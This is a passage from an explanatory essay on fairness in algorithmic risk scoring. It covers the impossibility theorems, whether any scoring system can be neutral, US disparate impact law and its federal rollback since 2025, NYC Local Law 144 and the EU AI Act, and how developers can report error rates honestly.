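The designers of the blind system know only districts and outcomes, so they cannot tell which version they are in. To find out, someone has to record group membership and compare neighbors from different groups. A system can therefore be blind without anyone collecting data on race or sex, but checking whether it is equally reliable across groups, or fair in its effects, requires that data.

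Deleting the proxy as well is not a safe default. Without the district, the system in the first version would lose its only useful information and give everyone a score of 0.41, which is on average 9 points too low for A and 9 points too high for B. In Reich and Vijaykumar's lending test, creditworthy people in both groups similarly got fewer loans after the lender dropped sensitive features.

### The argument that no scoring system is neutral

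A common argument combines the impossibility theorems with the choices that designers make:

1. Base rates differ between groups.
2. Prediction is imperfect.
3. Therefore every scoring system violates some criterion of equal treatment.
4. Each criterion answers a legitimate complaint, so some people have a legitimate complaint against every system.
5. Data alone do not determine which criterion to satisfy, what to predict, where to set the threshold or which groups to compare.
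6. Therefore someone has used a value judgment to decide whose complaint goes unanswered, and no scoring system is neutral.

For some target variables and some pairs of groups, base rates are equal. The theorems then do not force any fairness criterion to fail, though some may still fail, as in Hedden's two rooms. Small differences also matter less than large ones. If the base rates in A and B were 41% and 40% instead of 50% and 32%, and everyone still had a calibrated score of 0.8 or 0.2, Elzayn and Goldin's unfairness total would fall from 0.0298 to 0.0017. But a developer who relies on equal base rates needs them to be equal for every pair of groups anyone has reason to compare, and needs records that measure the trait equally well in each group.

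Some traits are easier to predict than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes predicting a future event from detecting a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone is its owner. A detector of present facts can be right almost every time, and then there is almost no unfairness to distribute. Rearrest is harder to predict because it depends partly on things that have not yet happened when the court calculates the score.

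With both premises in place, the violation follows by arithmetic for yes-or-no traits. (Outcomes with three or more values allow some exceptions.)

The premise about legitimate complaints is the most disputed. If Hedden is right that fairness requires at most calibration, a calibrated system can violate every other criterion without wronging anyone. Defenders of the argument could reply that a complaint may deserve an answer even if it is then rejected. A harmless defendant in jail is entitled to hear why the court used a score that flags harmless members of her group more often than those of other groups, even if the court has a good explanation. This reply preserves the premise but weakens the conclusion it supports, because a system is not necessarily unfair to people whose complaints have a good answer.

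Both sides of the COMPAS dispute can claim the principle of treating like cases alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, so appealing to it would not help. One side counts defendants as alike if they have the same score, and the other if they behave the same way later.

The premise about data is the hardest to deny. A table of outcomes cannot show how bad it is to jail a harmless person. Facts can still rule out a lot once people agree on an aim, as laboratory results did for the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. Some decisions also come out the same under any reasonable choice, so the value judgment behind them doesn't affect the result. This was true for many of the patients in Watson-Daniels and colleagues' study.

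Even if one criterion is the right one, its defenders reached that view by moral argument, so their system depends on a value judgment. The argument therefore refutes the claim that a scoring system involves no value judgment. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, it also refutes the claim that a system has equal effects in every sense at once. It does not refute claims of neutrality that mean only blindness, one rule or equal reliability. Kleinberg and colleagues write that outside a few special cases any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias," which is a weaker claim than that every set of scores is biased.

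### Value judgments without favoritism

A value judgment need not favor any group. Suppose a court decides that jailing a harmless person is three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, and therefore sets its threshold at 0.75. It then jails half of group A and a fifth of group B. The court has made a serious moral choice, but that choice doesn't refer to either group, and if the groups' scores were exchanged, the court would jail half of B and a fifth of A. Rudner and Jeffrey disagreed about who should make such choices, but neither thought making one was a sign of prejudice.

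One possible test for partiality is whether the designers would have chosen the same target, threshold and features if the groups had traded places. Outsiders can look for evidence in when those choices were made. A court that sets its threshold before seeing results by group has less opportunity to favor one group than a court that tries several thresholds and keeps the one whose results it prefers.

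A choice can pass the test and still be unacceptable. The maker of the hospital algorithm had a business reason, unrelated to race, to predict costs. But another target would have served hospitals about as well and selected many more Black patients. Once the company knew this, an innocent motive was no longer enough to defend the old target.

The argument also does not imply that all systems are equally unfair. A rival system could treat A as before but pick its 200 flags in B by lottery. It would flag 64 people in B with the trait and 136 without it, so the false positive rate in B would be 20%, the same as in A. The rival would then satisfy a criterion that the original system violates. Although both systems violate some fairness criterion, the rival is plainly worse for B, where it makes 392 mistakes instead of 200.

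Developers sometimes cite the impossibility theorems in their defense, but this defense applies only to gaps that the theorems make unavoidable. It doesn't cover COMPAS's overstatement of women's risk, which the theorems did not require.

### Judges and caseworkers face the same limits

The theorems showing that no scoring system can satisfy every criterion also apply to human decisions, so they don't support leaving the decisions to people instead. Chouldechova's identity contains only counts of people, so it holds whether a person or a scoring system sorted them. A judge who jails 500 people in A and 200 in B, with the same accuracy as the scoring system, produces the same error table and gives the same people grounds for complaint. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that their result holds equally for human decision-makers.

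People can also be biased in ways that the arithmetic does not force on them, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers.

Scoring systems and judges differ more in how easily someone can find their faults. An auditor can rerun a scoring system with one feature changed, or read its threshold directly. A judge can't forget a defendant's race and decide the case afresh, and a judge's threshold is unwritten and may change from case to case. But a judge can notice something the features don't record, such as a defendant's new job, and has to give reasons that a lawyer can challenge. Judges also differ from one another, so one judge's mistake does not affect every courtroom in a state, as a flaw in a shared score can.

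Most institutions are choosing between people deciding alone and people deciding with scores, so the claim of neutrality also matters because it can affect how people use the scores. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice because it seems rational or infallible. Officials may also follow it to reduce their own responsibility. A judge who believes that a score is free of value judgments has less reason to ask what it predicts or whether its errors matter in the case at hand. Judging whether a score improves decisions therefore requires evidence about the particular court or hospital, including how its staff use the score.

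### How American law selects a measure

A judge applying discrimination law has to choose between criteria, and US employment law uses more than one. The law firm Ogletree summarizes the two theories of discrimination under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more harshly on one group, and it can be illegal without any intent. An employer can avoid the most obvious kind of disparate treatment by being blind to the protected characteristic, but a disparate impact claim begins with unequal effects.

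The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The employer had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. Since 1991, Title VII has set out three steps for these cases. The worker must first show that a specific practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

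The best-known measure for the first step is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Because the rule compares success rates, it can hide large differences in failure rates. If 2% of one group and 10% of another fail a screening test, their pass rates are 98% and 90%. The ratio of those pass rates is 92%, so the test satisfies the rule even though the second group fails five times as often.

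Under the three steps, unequal selection rates prompt questions about a test, but the law does not require equal rates. An employer can keep a test that selects groups unequally if it measures what the job needs. The law thus avoids the main objection to requiring equal selection rates, which is that even a perfect predictor would fail. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), published while she was chair, explained how the existing rules might apply to AI hiring tools.

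US law limits how employers can reduce a gap between groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from setting different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, so they cannot use Hardt and colleagues' method of equalizing error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored other candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

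### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The EEOC then closed its investigations of charges that relied only on disparate impact. A former Amazon driver sued the agency over this in October 2025. She had alleged that delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this fell hardest on women. Other agencies changed rules outside employment. For example, Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that its civil rights regulations would prohibit only intentional discrimination.

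The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9, is the fullest statement of the new position. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. In the office's view, unequal effects matter only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. The office also concludes that an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.

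The office asks for equal treatment, which is close to two of the five claims, blindness and one rule, and says the Constitution has never guaranteed equal outcomes. It also regards a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That might cover a designer who chooses a different target variable to narrow a racial gap. Yet the statute still makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, and the office accepts that step. An employer who adopts the alternative because it has less impact could therefore seem to be discriminating intentionally by complying with the statute.

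The opinion is not a court ruling, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC. But the agency has acted on it. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines on selection procedures, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reports that the commission also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

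Disparate impact remains in the statute, and workers and state agencies can still sue over it. In July, when the rescission was still a plan, Ogletree pointed out that it would take away employers' standard method of proving that a test is job-related but leave them liable if they cannot prove it. Courts may continue to use the old method. California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Connecticut and Minnesota are among the states that allow disparate impact claims under their own law, according to Epstein Becker Green. So an employer who relies only on blindness may satisfy the federal agency and still lose in court.

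### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor examine automated hiring tools every year and to publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The comparison covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so it can reveal some disparities that audits of one attribute miss.

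The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company that says its tool "passed" is using a term the law does not define. The audit also does not measure outcomes. The system that flags 500 people in A and 200 in B has a ratio of 0.4. A system that chose 500 people from A and 200 from B by lottery would have the same ratio, although the two differ greatly in how well they find people with the trait.

EU directives ban indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directives set no fixed percentage, so courts must decide which comparison shows a disadvantage and how large a gap is too large. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics.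 A system that sorts people into new categories unrelated to these characteristics can treat them unfairly without breaking such laws.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct those biases. This helps designers of blind systems, who otherwise cannot check their systems' effects. The Act does not specify which fairness criterion developers must meet. Its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for systems like these.

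### What a developer can truthfully claim

A developer can drop the word "neutral" and state the specific claims that the evidence supports. For the system that scores A and B, an accurate description might read:

> The system does not use group membership and applies the same threshold to everyone. In tests on 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, 80% of the people it flagged in each group had the trait. It flagged 50% of A and 20% of B. Among people without the trait, it flagged 20% of A and 5.9% of B. Among people with the trait, it missed 20% of A and 50% of B. The threshold suits users who consider a missed case anywhere from a quarter as bad to four times as bad as a false alarm.

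A critic could check every sentence in this description, and the unfavorable figures appear beside the favorable ones. Publishing the full error table for each group would be better still. The table has only four numbers per group, and readers can use them to calculate whichever ratio they consider important. For scores, the equivalent is a count of the people with and without the trait at each score in each group.

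Along with the numbers, the developer should name the target variable, explain what it stands in for, and describe any evidence that the records capture it less completely for some groups. Northpointe could support the claim "rearrested within two years" from court records, but "likely to reoffend" goes beyond them. Buyers also need to know where and when the test data come from, because Smart Check behaved differently on live applications than on old ones. A list of the groups and combinations that the developer tested, with their sizes, shows readers which comparisons are missing.

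The developer should also disclose the main alternatives it considered, how each would have changed the results for each group, and why it rejected them. If buyers set their own thresholds, the developer can publish error tables for several possible thresholds. A court or hospital can then publish the threshold it picks, the trade-off it implies between mistakes, and the name of the official who approved it.
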